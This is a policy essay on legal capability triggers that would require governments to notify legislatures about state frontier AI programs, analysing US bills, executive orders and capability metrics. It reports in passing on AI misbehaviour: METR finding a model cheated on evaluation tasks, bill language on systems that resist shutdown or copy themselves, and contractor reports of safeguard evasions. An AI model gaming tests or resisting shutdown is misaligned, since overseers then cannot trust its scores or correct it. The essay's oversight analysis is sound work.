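# Capability triggers for notifying legislatures about state frontier AI programs

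## What a capability trigger is and which government programs it would cover

A capability trigger is a legal test that, once a government AI program meets it, requires the executive to notify the legislature. The test is based on what the program's AI systems can do, or on a measurable proxy such as the amount of computation used to build them. Legislatures already require notice of some other actions that executives take quickly or in secret. In the United States, the President must report covert actions to the congressional intelligence committees and notify Congress before large arms sales.

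Suppose a defense laboratory trains a new model in a classified program. Over some months, its engineers hand the model more and more of their own work, such as writing training code, running experiments, and choosing which experiments to run next. Eventually the model does most of that work. Nothing has gone wrong, nobody has overspent, and the annual report isn't due until spring. The laboratory's director knows about the change, and perhaps the secretary does too. But no statute sets when legislators must be told, so they may find out late or not at all, even though they approve the funding and would have to write any new rules.

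### How a trigger differs from other reporting rules

The usual ways of informing a legislature would all miss this case, for different reasons. A calendar report is due on a set date, regardless of events. If it is quarterly, the change at the laboratory can be almost three months old before anyone outside reads about it.

A spending threshold is easy to measure, but it can miss changes in how a program uses AI. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more to disclose their security practices to the defense secretary. The laboratory in the example moved to automated research without a new contract, by changing how it used a model it had already paid for.

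The same Senate bill would require contractors to report incidents, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Contractors would file these reports only when something goes wrong, but a program can reach a very high level of capability without an incident.

A capability trigger requires notice to the legislature but lets the program continue while legislators read it, unlike rules that stop the work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a design for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all cognitive work, proposes both kinds of rule and argues that the reporting threshold should be well below the pausing threshold. This seems right. A drafter can tolerate more false alarms from a reporting rule, because a notice sent when the threshold hasn't really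 been crossed leads to an unneeded briefing rather than a stopped project. In that design, however, reports go to the project's leadership, auditors and risk team, so anyone adapting it for a legislature has to add a requirement to notify legislators.

The United States has one capability test with a named official to apply it. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". However, the order concerns private companies' models, and companies take part voluntarily and disclose information to the executive branch. As of October 2026, the administration had not published the resulting framework.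 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers as one of the open questions.

### What a trigger could measure

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the leading edge of capability. Because that edge moves, legislators who want a fixed definition usually set a numerical threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July 2026, sets it at more than 10^26 operations of computing power, for models with broad training data and general uses.

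That number measures training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of pieces of text it learns from. Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion pieces of text, which gives roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a sixteenth of the bill's threshold. Effective compute adjusts the raw count for better algorithms, so that equal figures mean roughly equal capability.

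A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified task, usually a dangerous one, such as breaking into a defended network or guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen. The result depends on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and further training to bring out the model's full ability. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation.

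AI research automation is the degree to which AI systems do the work of developing AI. One way to express it is as a speed-up factor. If a team would need twelve months for an advance without AI help and needs four with it, the factor is three. Research automation is what changed in the laboratory above, and it matters for oversight because each model then shortens the wait for the next one, while the legislature's calendar stays the same.

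A statute could also require experts inside the program to declare when, in their judgment, the model has reached a described level. Most evidence about all four measures comes from private laboratories, and applying it to a state program is an inference because such a program is secret and has different incentives.

### Four forms of state program

"State" here means a national government, not one of the fifty American states. A state frontier AI program is a government effort that trains, commissions, holds or directs AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. Each of those verbs covers an arrangement that a narrower definition could miss. The same laboratory model could fall under different verbs depending on who employs the engineers, who has the weights and who gives the orders.

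**The government trains the model itself.** This arrangement is possibly the rarest at the frontier, though it is the one most people picture. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as among the largest customers of a technology that it did not design and cannot replicate (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). But the government's means of training models are growing. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), President Trump ordered the Secretary of Energy to build a platform on national-laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud systems to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents that automate research workflows. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports a first-year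 total of 297 projects. Technology companies including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the associated consortium, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026).

Genesis is probably not a state frontier AI program today. A model for fusion physics or new materials can be far less capable than frontier general models, and automating a chemistry laboratory is different from automating AI research. But the platform must support large-scale model training, and the same machines could later be used for a general model. A trigger based on what the program builds, rather than on what its founding order calls it, would apply if that happened.

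**A contractor trains the model for the government.** The engineers work for a company, in the company's data center, to an agency's specification, so on paper the agency develops nothing. The company also learns before the agency does that the model has crossed a capability threshold, so a duty that binds only officials starts late unless the contract requires the company to tell the agency. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier companies. As Vincent describes them, these contracts bought access to existing commercial capabilities and did not commission a new model. An outsider might have trouble telling when a contract for access had become a contract to build a new model.

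**The government holds a commercial model's weights and adapts them.** The state can then reach the frontier with very little training of its own. It trains the finished model further on secret data, connects it to secret tools and perhaps removes the maker's restrictions. A definition based on who trained the model would attribute it to the company, and counting only the government's own compute would give a tiny total.

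Current American policy leans towards this form. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued in June 2026, President Trump told national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and allowed them to customize it internally or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. A month earlier, the Department of Defense, also called the War Department, had announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers deployment on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that level 6 handles secret data and that some of the eight companies were still settling details. Anthropic, whose models were the first on classified military networks, is not among the eight. The administration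 blacklisted the company in February 2026 after it refused to loosen limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites reports that the military was still struggling to remove Anthropic's model Claude from critical systems.

The announcement doesn't specify who controls the weights on those networks, so it is hard to tell whether the government "holds" these models in the strict sense. That question matters less under the June directive, which requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. For a legislator's purposes, a model that its maker can't switch off or change without permission is very close to one the government holds. The definition of "holds" should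 therefore depend on control rather than legal ownership. The trigger also needs to exclude ordinary purchases, or Congress will get notices about office software. The War Department reports more than 1.3 million users of its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and most of their use is presumably of no interest to an oversight committee.

**The government compels a company to follow its direction.** In this version the government need not own, pay for or store the model. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept national defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. By taking up the available computing power, the executive might effectively ban frontier training outside a government project without nationalizing any company, though it is debatable whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.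 In February, Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that the Act was already part of the background to the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic.

The administration has since gone from threatening to compel AI companies to doing it. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced them out of public access. The Center for American Progress calls this an emerging system of de facto licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. Later that month the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described OpenAI's GPT 5.6 as apparently limited to a few American companies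 at the government's request. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

Ordering a developer to withhold a model is different from ordering one to be built, but the two can lead to much the same situation. Just Security raises the possibility that a government and a developer never release a model broadly and keep it indefinitely among themselves and a few "trusted partners". If that model did most of its makers' research, the arrangement would differ from the laboratory in the example only in name.

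This is also the hardest form to draft for. A broad reading of "directs" would cover every company that ever needed an export license. The term might reasonably be limited to orders that determine what a company trains, or that reserve the use of a model to the government and those it selects. Voluntary access before release, which Executive Order 14409 caps at 30 days, would then not be covered unless the government extended it or made it less voluntary.

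The effect of different wordings on the four forms looks roughly like this:

| Wording in the statute | Government trains | Contractor trains | Government holds and adapts | Government compels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that an agency develops | Covered | Missed | Arguable | Missed |
| A model that an agency develops or pays others to develop | Covered | Covered | Arguable | Missed if no money changes hands |
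| A model that an agency owns or operates | Covered | Missed until delivery | Covered if the agency runs it | Missed |
| A model that an agency trains, commissions, holds or directs | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Where reports go now

The executive branch requires reports on these efforts, but according to their public texts, the reports stay within that branch. The Secretary of Energy reports annually to the President, through two White House officials, on Genesis, including the platform's status and capabilities. Under the June directive, agency heads who exempt an AI company from contract termination must report this to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The directive also provides for a classified annex, and its public text does not mention Congress. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI work under Director of National Intelligence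 Jay Clayton, reports to the President and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Officials can brief Congress voluntarily, and committees can ask for information if they know what to ask about. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the piece with Nguyen, sees a clear breakdown in trust between the White House and Congress on AI, so relying on voluntary briefings looks optimistic. Several pending bills on military AI would add reporting requirements.

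Some governments outside the United States have trained general models more openly. Two federal technical universities and the national supercomputing center in Switzerland built Apertus. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi built the Falcon models, and the largest of these, from 2023, used less compute than Apertus. Neither is close to the frontier, but they show that governments outside the United States already train general models in-house. Little is public about what China's government trains for its own secret use. The recipient of a notice would also differ by country. In Britain, the natural choice would be the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already see classified material, but some legislatures have no such body.

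### Why laws on private developers leave a gap

General AI safety law might not cover state programs. The FRONTIER Act bill, for example, defines a frontier developer as an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and a foundation model as one that someone makes available or uses in such commerce. A model that never leaves a classified network does not fit these definitions well. The heavier duties, including a published safety framework and a yearly audit, apply only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A government laboratory could spend many times that amount and still be exempt from these duties because it had no revenue.

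The bill would cover a contractor that also sells to the public, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The company would therefore have to assess whether its model could help a stranger build a weapon, but could leave out what the government lawfully does with the same model. The scope of this exclusion depends heavily on what counts as "lawful", the word at the center of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had demanded use for all lawful purposes. Nguyen observes that nobody has settled whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. The bill's supervisor is an Under Secretary of Commerce, so even a company that complied fully would inform the executive first.

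The European Union's AI Act contains a broader exclusion. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever kind of entity carries out the activity. Because of the word "exclusively," a company that sells the same general model to hospitals and to an army must still meet the Act's requirements for civilian use. The Act would not apply to the army's own version of the model after further training on secret data.

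## What current law and pending bills would require the US government to report

Defense legislation comes closer to filling this gap than general AI law does, because it binds the Pentagon directly and can bind companies through their contracts. Congress sets defense policy through a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year, and members use it to add reporting duties. How useful such a duty would be for a state frontier AI program depends on what event triggers it, who decides that the event has happened, and how many days the executive then has to report.

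The act for fiscal year 2026, which is in force, sets reporting deadlines by date. Section 1533 sets up a team from across the Department of Defense to assess and oversee its AI models. Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to study more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches human experts across most fields. The report on the committee's work is due on January 31, 2027, regardless of what happens before then. If the defense laboratory in the earlier example handed most of its research to a model in February 2027, the report would already have been submitted and would not cover the change.

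### Events that would start a duty

Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), a bill from June 2026, comes closest to a capability trigger. It would make the Pentagon's AI contractors report "covered incidents" to the Pentagon. Most of these are security failures, such as stolen model weights, foreign infiltration or poisoned training data. But the list also includes "materially concerning model behavior", which covers materially increased capability for cyber offense and "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems". This is very nearly what changed at the laboratory. After a contractor's report, the Secretary of Defense would have to tell the armed services committees of both chambers.

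The phrase "materially increased capability" begins a long list in the bill, and it is unclear how much of the list it applies to. If it applies to automated AI research, a company reports when its model gets materially better at such research. If it doesn't, any automated AI research counts, and most frontier companies would probably have something to report on the first day. The bill also gives no baseline for "increased", so a model that gradually takes over AI research might never improve enough from one month to the next for its maker to call the change material. Comparing each model with the last level reported to the department would fix that.

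A more serious problem is that the behavior counts as a covered incident only if the department has not already heard about it. That is reasonable for contractors, who shouldn't have to file the same report twice, but the duty to notify Congress uses the same definition. If a company mentions to Pentagon officials in a routine meeting that its model now does most of its own research, the behavior is no longer a covered incident. The company then has no report to file, and the Secretary arguably has nothing to send to the committees. A drafter could fix this by making the exception depend on what Congress has heard rather than what the department has heard.

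The duty to notify Congress also starts when the Department of Defense itself discovers a covered incident, so it could apply to a model that a defense laboratory trained in-house. But the section's heading refers only to contractors, and it isn't clear when a department would count as having disclosed an incident to itself. The bill covers only the Department of Defense, so it would not apply to the Energy Department's Genesis platform.

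S. 4656 would separately require the Secretary to notify the committees before the department first deploys a category of "high-consequence" AI application, such as AI that supports lethal targeting or cyber operations against outside systems. This notice would help an oversight committee, but it wouldn't work as a capability trigger. It is due only for the first deployment in a category, so the department could put a much stronger model into targeting software already in the field without notifying the committees again. "Operational deployment" also excludes testing and experimentation in a controlled environment, which is probably how a laboratory would describe a model doing AI research. The bill's rules on autonomous weapons handle upgrades better, because the Secretary's certification to Congress must list any substantial change to a system's algorithms since the previous certification.

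Representative Valerie Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) has a different trigger and a harsher consequence. It would amend the 2027 defense act to bar the department from spending money on an advanced AI system that can "recursively and materially enhance its own capabilities" unless a human authorizes each enhancement. The ban also covers advanced systems that resist shutdown or copy themselves without permission. A system counts as advanced if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act bill, or if it reaches scores that the Secretary sets on benchmarks for skills such as reasoning, coding and autonomous planning. Apertus, a Swiss model far from the frontier, took about sixty times that much compute, so almost any large general model would qualify on compute alone, and the benchmarks would matter mainly for small models.

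The ban therefore depends on whether a human authorized the enhancement. In the laboratory example, the model writes the code and picks the experiments, but the director may well sign off on each new version. Every enhancement is then authorized, however little the director understands of how the model produced it, and the ban does not apply. The wording is also very broad because it covers systems that "could through reasonably foreseeable use or modification" behave in these ways, and a strong coding model with access to its own training code might fit that description. So the ban could miss a program that has automated its research and still cut off money for models the Pentagon already uses. Wording this broad would suit a reporting duty better than a funding ban.

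Another *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, from Representative Pat Harrigan (2026), would have the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer write internal definitions for tiers of AGI. The definitions would emphasize the capabilities that matter most for national security, including model autonomy, strategic deception and research that produces more powerful AI. The officer would also assess the value of a centralized, highly secure, department-led project to develop AGI.

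The tiers and the study supply most of what a capability trigger needs, but the amendment doesn't connect them, so no duty would start when a system reached a tier. The study's listed topics are the project's chain of command, size, location, staffing, security and emergency plans, with nothing on what to tell Congress. A new analytical cell would continuously monitor the progress of China and other adversaries toward AGI, but the amendment creates no equivalent for the department's own progress. A drafter could turn the amendment into a trigger by adding a sentence that requires notice within a set number of days once any model that the department trains, commissions, holds or directs reaches a named tier. That sentence would need a rule on changing the tiers, since the department could otherwise redefine them itself.

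### Who decides that the event has happened

The contractor duties in S. 4656 apply only to companies that supply a "frontier" model, and a model is frontier only if the Secretary of Defense designates it as significant for national security because of its scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse. The Secretary must consult the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and, as appropriate, the Secretary of Commerce. But the bill has no numerical threshold, no deadline for designations, and no procedure for challenging a failure to designate. If the Secretary designated no models, no contractor would have to report, and the committees would hear only about incidents that the department found itself. Executive Order 14409 gives the director of the NSA a similar power over "covered frontier models", though for a voluntary scheme.

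One argument for this discretion is that a Secretary can designate a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss, without waiting for Congress to amend the threshold. But the official who decides which models count also runs the programs that use them. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which makes this a bad time to rely on the Pentagon's willingness to designate models.

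Once the Secretary has designated a model, the company that made it is the first to judge whether a behavior is reportable. The time limit starts when the company discovers a behavior that the Secretary's guidance specifies, or one that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material. This seems a good test because a company can't escape the duty to report by sincerely believing the behavior was unimportant, and can't put off reporting because guidance hasn't been issued.

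The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, the contractor bill that Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, looks weaker on this point and stronger on others. As Vincent describes it, a company would have seven days to report worrying conduct by a model after discovering that the conduct is material, so a slow internal review could delay the start of that period. But the bill identifies companies mainly by the value of their contracts, which leaves the Secretary less room to exempt one by doing nothing. It would also make companies certify, at least every 90 days, that the information they have given the Pentagon is still accurate and complete, including information about past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions. If the Pentagon's regulations also required companies to report how much AI research their models do, a company would have to correct an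 outdated answer within about three months, even if nobody there regarded the change as an incident.

Foushee sets out the most careful procedure of all, for deciding whether a system poses an "unacceptable risk to human control". The Secretary decides, but only under criteria, an evidentiary standard and a testing protocol that the department must set by regulation within a year. The contractor is notified of a proposed finding and can respond, and the department reviews each finding at least every two years. Congress, however, has no right to be notified of a finding.

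The amendment doesn't say who decides whether a system falls under the ban on self-enhancing systems, which presumably leaves the decision to whoever approves the spending. The Secretary could also narrow this ban. The definition of a material enhancement excludes routine fine-tuning, training on human feedback within the system's existing range, automated adjustment of training settings, adaptation while the model is in use, and "other standard model improvement processes" that the Secretary may specify by regulation. If automated AI research became standard practice, a Secretary could try to add it to the exclusions. Critics could reasonably object that the exclusions are meant only for processes that don't materially alter what a system can do, but the regulation would already be in effect.

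### How many days follow

S. 4656 sets these time limits:

| Event | Who decides it has happened | Time limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, foreign infiltration, supply-chain compromise or data poisoning | Contractor | 72 hours after discovery | Pentagon |
| Material vulnerability or materially concerning model behavior | Contractor, using the Secretary's guidance or the reasonable-person test | 7 days after discovery | Pentagon |
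| Contractor's report arrives, or the department discovers an incident | Secretary | 7 days | Armed services committees |
| First deployment of a category of high-consequence application | Secretary | 15 days before, or up to 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances | Armed services committees |
| Fielding of a permitted autonomous weapon | Secretary | 30 days before | Congressional defense committees |

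A contractor that discovers a new capability, such as a model that can do most of the company's AI research, must tell the Pentagon within seven days. The Secretary must then tell the committees within another seven, so they could learn of it up to 14 days after the discovery. News of stolen weights would reach the committees within ten days. If the department makes the discovery itself, the limit is seven days.

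These figures describe the notice lag, the time between when a program learns that it has crossed a threshold and when the legislature hears of it. Two weeks is quick compared with annual reporting. But the bill does not limit the detection lag, the time between when a program crosses a threshold and when it learns that it has. The reporting section would require contractors to report what they discover, but not to run tests that would lead to a discovery.

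The step from the Pentagon to Congress also contains a drafting error. Section 5(f) gives the Secretary seven days to notify Congress after receiving an initial report "under subsection (b)", but subsection (b) covers the department's guidance to contractors. The reports and their deadlines are in subsection (c), so under a literal reading no contractor could file the report that starts the Secretary's deadline. A court would probably read the reference as subsection (c). The seven days also start when the department discovers an incident, which arguably happens when it opens the contractor's report. Still, few people could sue over a late notice about a classified model, so the reference is worth correcting before the bill moves. A smaller gap is that contractors have no deadline for initial reports on any kinds of incident the Secretary adds to the list.

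The committees may learn little about capability from the notice, because its required contents suit a security breach. The Secretary must describe the incident, name the affected model, give the means of compromise or misuse, and explain what the department has done to contain the incident. The Secretary must also assess the potential impact on the department's missions, and that assessment is the natural place to explain what the model can now do. But no item requires evaluation results, or an estimate of how much research the model does or how much faster the research now moves.

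The Secretary must normally give notice of high-consequence uses 15 days in advance, which allows the committees to ask questions before the system is in use. The Secretary alone determines whether extraordinary circumstances justify giving notice afterwards, but has to explain them in the notice. The bill does not require similar advance notice for capability, although the people running a program often know months ahead that they will train a much larger model.

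The two amendments to the 2027 act mostly return to triggering reports by date. Foushee's amendment would require a report on the department's AI risks 180 days after enactment, with a public summary 30 days later. From the following year, the Secretary would certify annually that the bans "remain appropriately calibrated to current risk". That certificate concerns the wording of the law, so a Secretary could sign it truthfully without saying whether any system had crossed the line. Harrigan's amendment would also require a first report at 180 days, on the structure, staffing and aims of the AGI effort. A second report, with findings about AGI, could come another 180 days later, with further reports at yearly intervals, in which time a model could go through several generations.

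### What became of the proposals in Congress

Congress had not finished the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by mid-October 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. The Senate Armed Services Committee had reported its bill, S. 4784, in June, but a vote to move toward floor debate failed on July 14, with 50 in favor and 46 against. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists documents from the House stages but no conference text, the compromise version that negotiators from the two chambers write.

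Harrigan's amendment advanced furthest. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Floor Amendment Tracker* records that the House agreed to it by voice vote, in a block with dozens of others. The tracker's one-sentence summary mentions tracking China's AI capabilities and preparing to counter adversaries' AI. It doesn't mention AGI or the possible Department-led project, so some members may not have realized they were ordering a study of such a project. The provision still needs the Senate's agreement.

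Foushee's amendment probably never reached a vote. The House allowed 320 floor amendments. The tracker's second block of them is alphabetical by sponsor and goes from Foster to Fry without listing Foushee.

The House did accept, also by voice vote, something close to the milder half of the Banks-Gillibrand bill, months before the senators proposed it. Representative Ronny Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Secretary issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. Congress would get a single report on the guidance by July 1, 2028. The senators' bill would add mandatory reports from contractors.

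S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on June 2, a week before the committee wrote its version of the defense act, largely in closed session. In October, Gillibrand was still pressing for much the same contractor reports, and told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Her continued push suggests the June proposal had made little progress.

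The House is willing to set reporting deadlines triggered by concrete events. It agreed to an amendment by Representative Nick Begich, also in the House Armed Services Committee's tracker, that gives operationally critical contractors 72 hours to report any Chinese-linked hardware or software they discover in their covered networks. No comparable deadline for AI capability has got as far, perhaps partly because a contractor can check who made a circuit board far more easily than it can judge whether a model's research ability has materially increased. The House also voted to reauthorize the Defense Production Act, which an administration might use to compel a company to build a model.

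Of the enacted and proposed texts, only S. 4656 would require the Secretary to notify Congress because of what a model can do. Harrigan's tiers are further along in the legislative process, but the text the House accepted would allow the department to conclude that one of its own systems had reached the highest tier and wait until the next annual report to mention it.

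## How to judge a trigger: objectivity, resistance to manipulation and speed of detection

Under S. 4656, contractors would report "materially increased capability", but two honest officials could disagree about whether the same test results showed a material increase. Replacing the phrase with a number would settle that disagreement but could create other problems, because a program can deliberately keep some numbers low and may learn others months late.

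A drafter can compare triggers on three tests. A trigger is objective if two competent people with the same records would agree on whether the program has crossed the threshold. It resists manipulation if officials who want to avoid notifying the legislature would have to give up something valuable to keep the program below the threshold. It is fast if the legislature learns of the crossing soon after it happens.

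### Objectivity and validity

Drafters can check objectivity before a bill passes by giving the same file to two separate teams and counting how often they disagree. A trigger that passes this check can still be useless if it lacks validity, meaning that it doesn't track what legislators care about. A spending threshold, for example, could pass but would have missed the change at the defense laboratory.

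The best-known measure of AI capability has trouble with both. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reports each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Testers run a model six times on each task, fit a curve relating success to task length, and find where the curve crosses 50% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

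Suppose a statute had required notice at 16 hours. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is below that threshold, but the top of the interval is far above it, so an official could defend either giving notice or not giving it unless the statute specified which figure to use.

How a test is scored can matter even more. In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Two testers with identical records could therefore report time horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20.

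The human completion times are uncertain too. METR had no valid human times for 29% of its tasks and used expert values instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

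A statute could remove most of this disagreement by specifying the scoring rule, the statistical method and the relevant end of the interval in advance, but it might choose them badly. For example, if cheating counted as failure, a program whose model cheated often would get a low score and have little reason to correct it.

Validity is harder to fix by drafting. METR built its older task suite mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, covers abilities more relevant to AI research. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its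 staff found none of the results useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are open to doubt because Naam derived the benchmark-based horizons from a capability index rather than from direct METR measurements. Still, a trigger based on benchmark tasks could require notice long before a program's models could do the program's own research.

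Even a good definition works only if the people applying it have the same records. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside readers can't repeat the judgment. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain how to put it together. A classified program would probably give legislators less to check.

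### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Measures closer to the danger itself tend to be harder for two people to agree on. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this trade-off for private companies.

A developer can measure training compute easily and forecast it early, but compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. A capability threshold is based on specific abilities, such as giving working instructions for a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might cap how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. A risk threshold comes closest to what legislators care about because it accounts for how many people would misuse the model and how well society can defend itself, but nobody can yet estimate the probability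 of harm reliably.

Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter for models that need closer attention, and capability as the main trigger for safety measures. Risk estimates would mostly help set the capability thresholds. The same division makes sense for a notice statute, though applying it to a state program is an inference. Two analysts could probably agree on whether a model had completed a specified cyberattack in a test, but would be much less likely to agree on the probability that a classified model will cause a billion dollars of damage.

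A statute could leave an agency to define the hard term later, but this can take years. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law attaches several duties to "severe risk" without defining it. The proposal also relies on measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates its own development, although there is no agreed way to measure it. Khan compares this with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. If it took that long to define the trigger for a notice duty, several generations of models could appear without a notice.

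### Resistance to manipulation

A drafter can judge how hard a trigger is to avoid by finding the easiest lawful way for a program to stay below the threshold while keeping the capability. Lawful methods matter most because falsifying records requires several people to risk prosecution. There are at least three lawful methods, and each needs a different remedy.

**Gaming the measure.** The program runs the test but puts little effort into elicitation. For example, it might skip METR's step of choosing tools for the model and fixing spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. The program's report would still contain no false statement. Staying below a compute threshold would usually be harder, because the program would have to train a smaller model or find a way to divide the total. Companies often want high scores to impress customers, while a state program avoiding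 notice would want low ones, so the public record of company testing is weak evidence of how much effort a secret program would put into elicitation.

Officials face no penalty for not measuring a capability under a law that requires them to report only what they discover, as S. 4656 does. Evaluators can also leave gaps unintentionally. METR has limited capacity, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without time horizons. A statute could require tests on fixed dates and treat a missing result as crossing the threshold, so a program that didn't test would still have to send a notice.

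**Redefining the term.** The Pentagon could change which models meet a trigger by rewriting the tiers in Harrigan's amendment or adding to the exclusions in Foushee's, without changing the models themselves. Honest revisions can have the same effect. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and in November it changed the tasks. If a statute simply referred to METR's time horizon, a correction could move a model above or below the threshold. One solution is to keep any new definition from taking effect until the committees have received the old and new versions, with the program's current score under each.

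Writing the threshold down in advance makes it harder to decide later that a high result is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues recognize that a fixed risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Any number in a notice statute probably creates a similar incentive, so a drafter who sets a firm threshold should spend at least as much effort on specifying who runs the test and how as on choosing the number.

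### Speed and the cost of delay

The total delay before a legislature hears of a crossing is the detection lag plus the notice lag. If the law requires a certifier to make a formal finding before notice goes out, certification is the first part of the notice lag. Certification should have its own time limit, since a disputed finding could otherwise delay the notice indefinitely.

If a capability measure doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a total lag of L days. With a doubling time of 120 days, it grows by a factor of about 1.08 over a lag of 14 days, about 1.7 over 90 days, and about 8 over a year.

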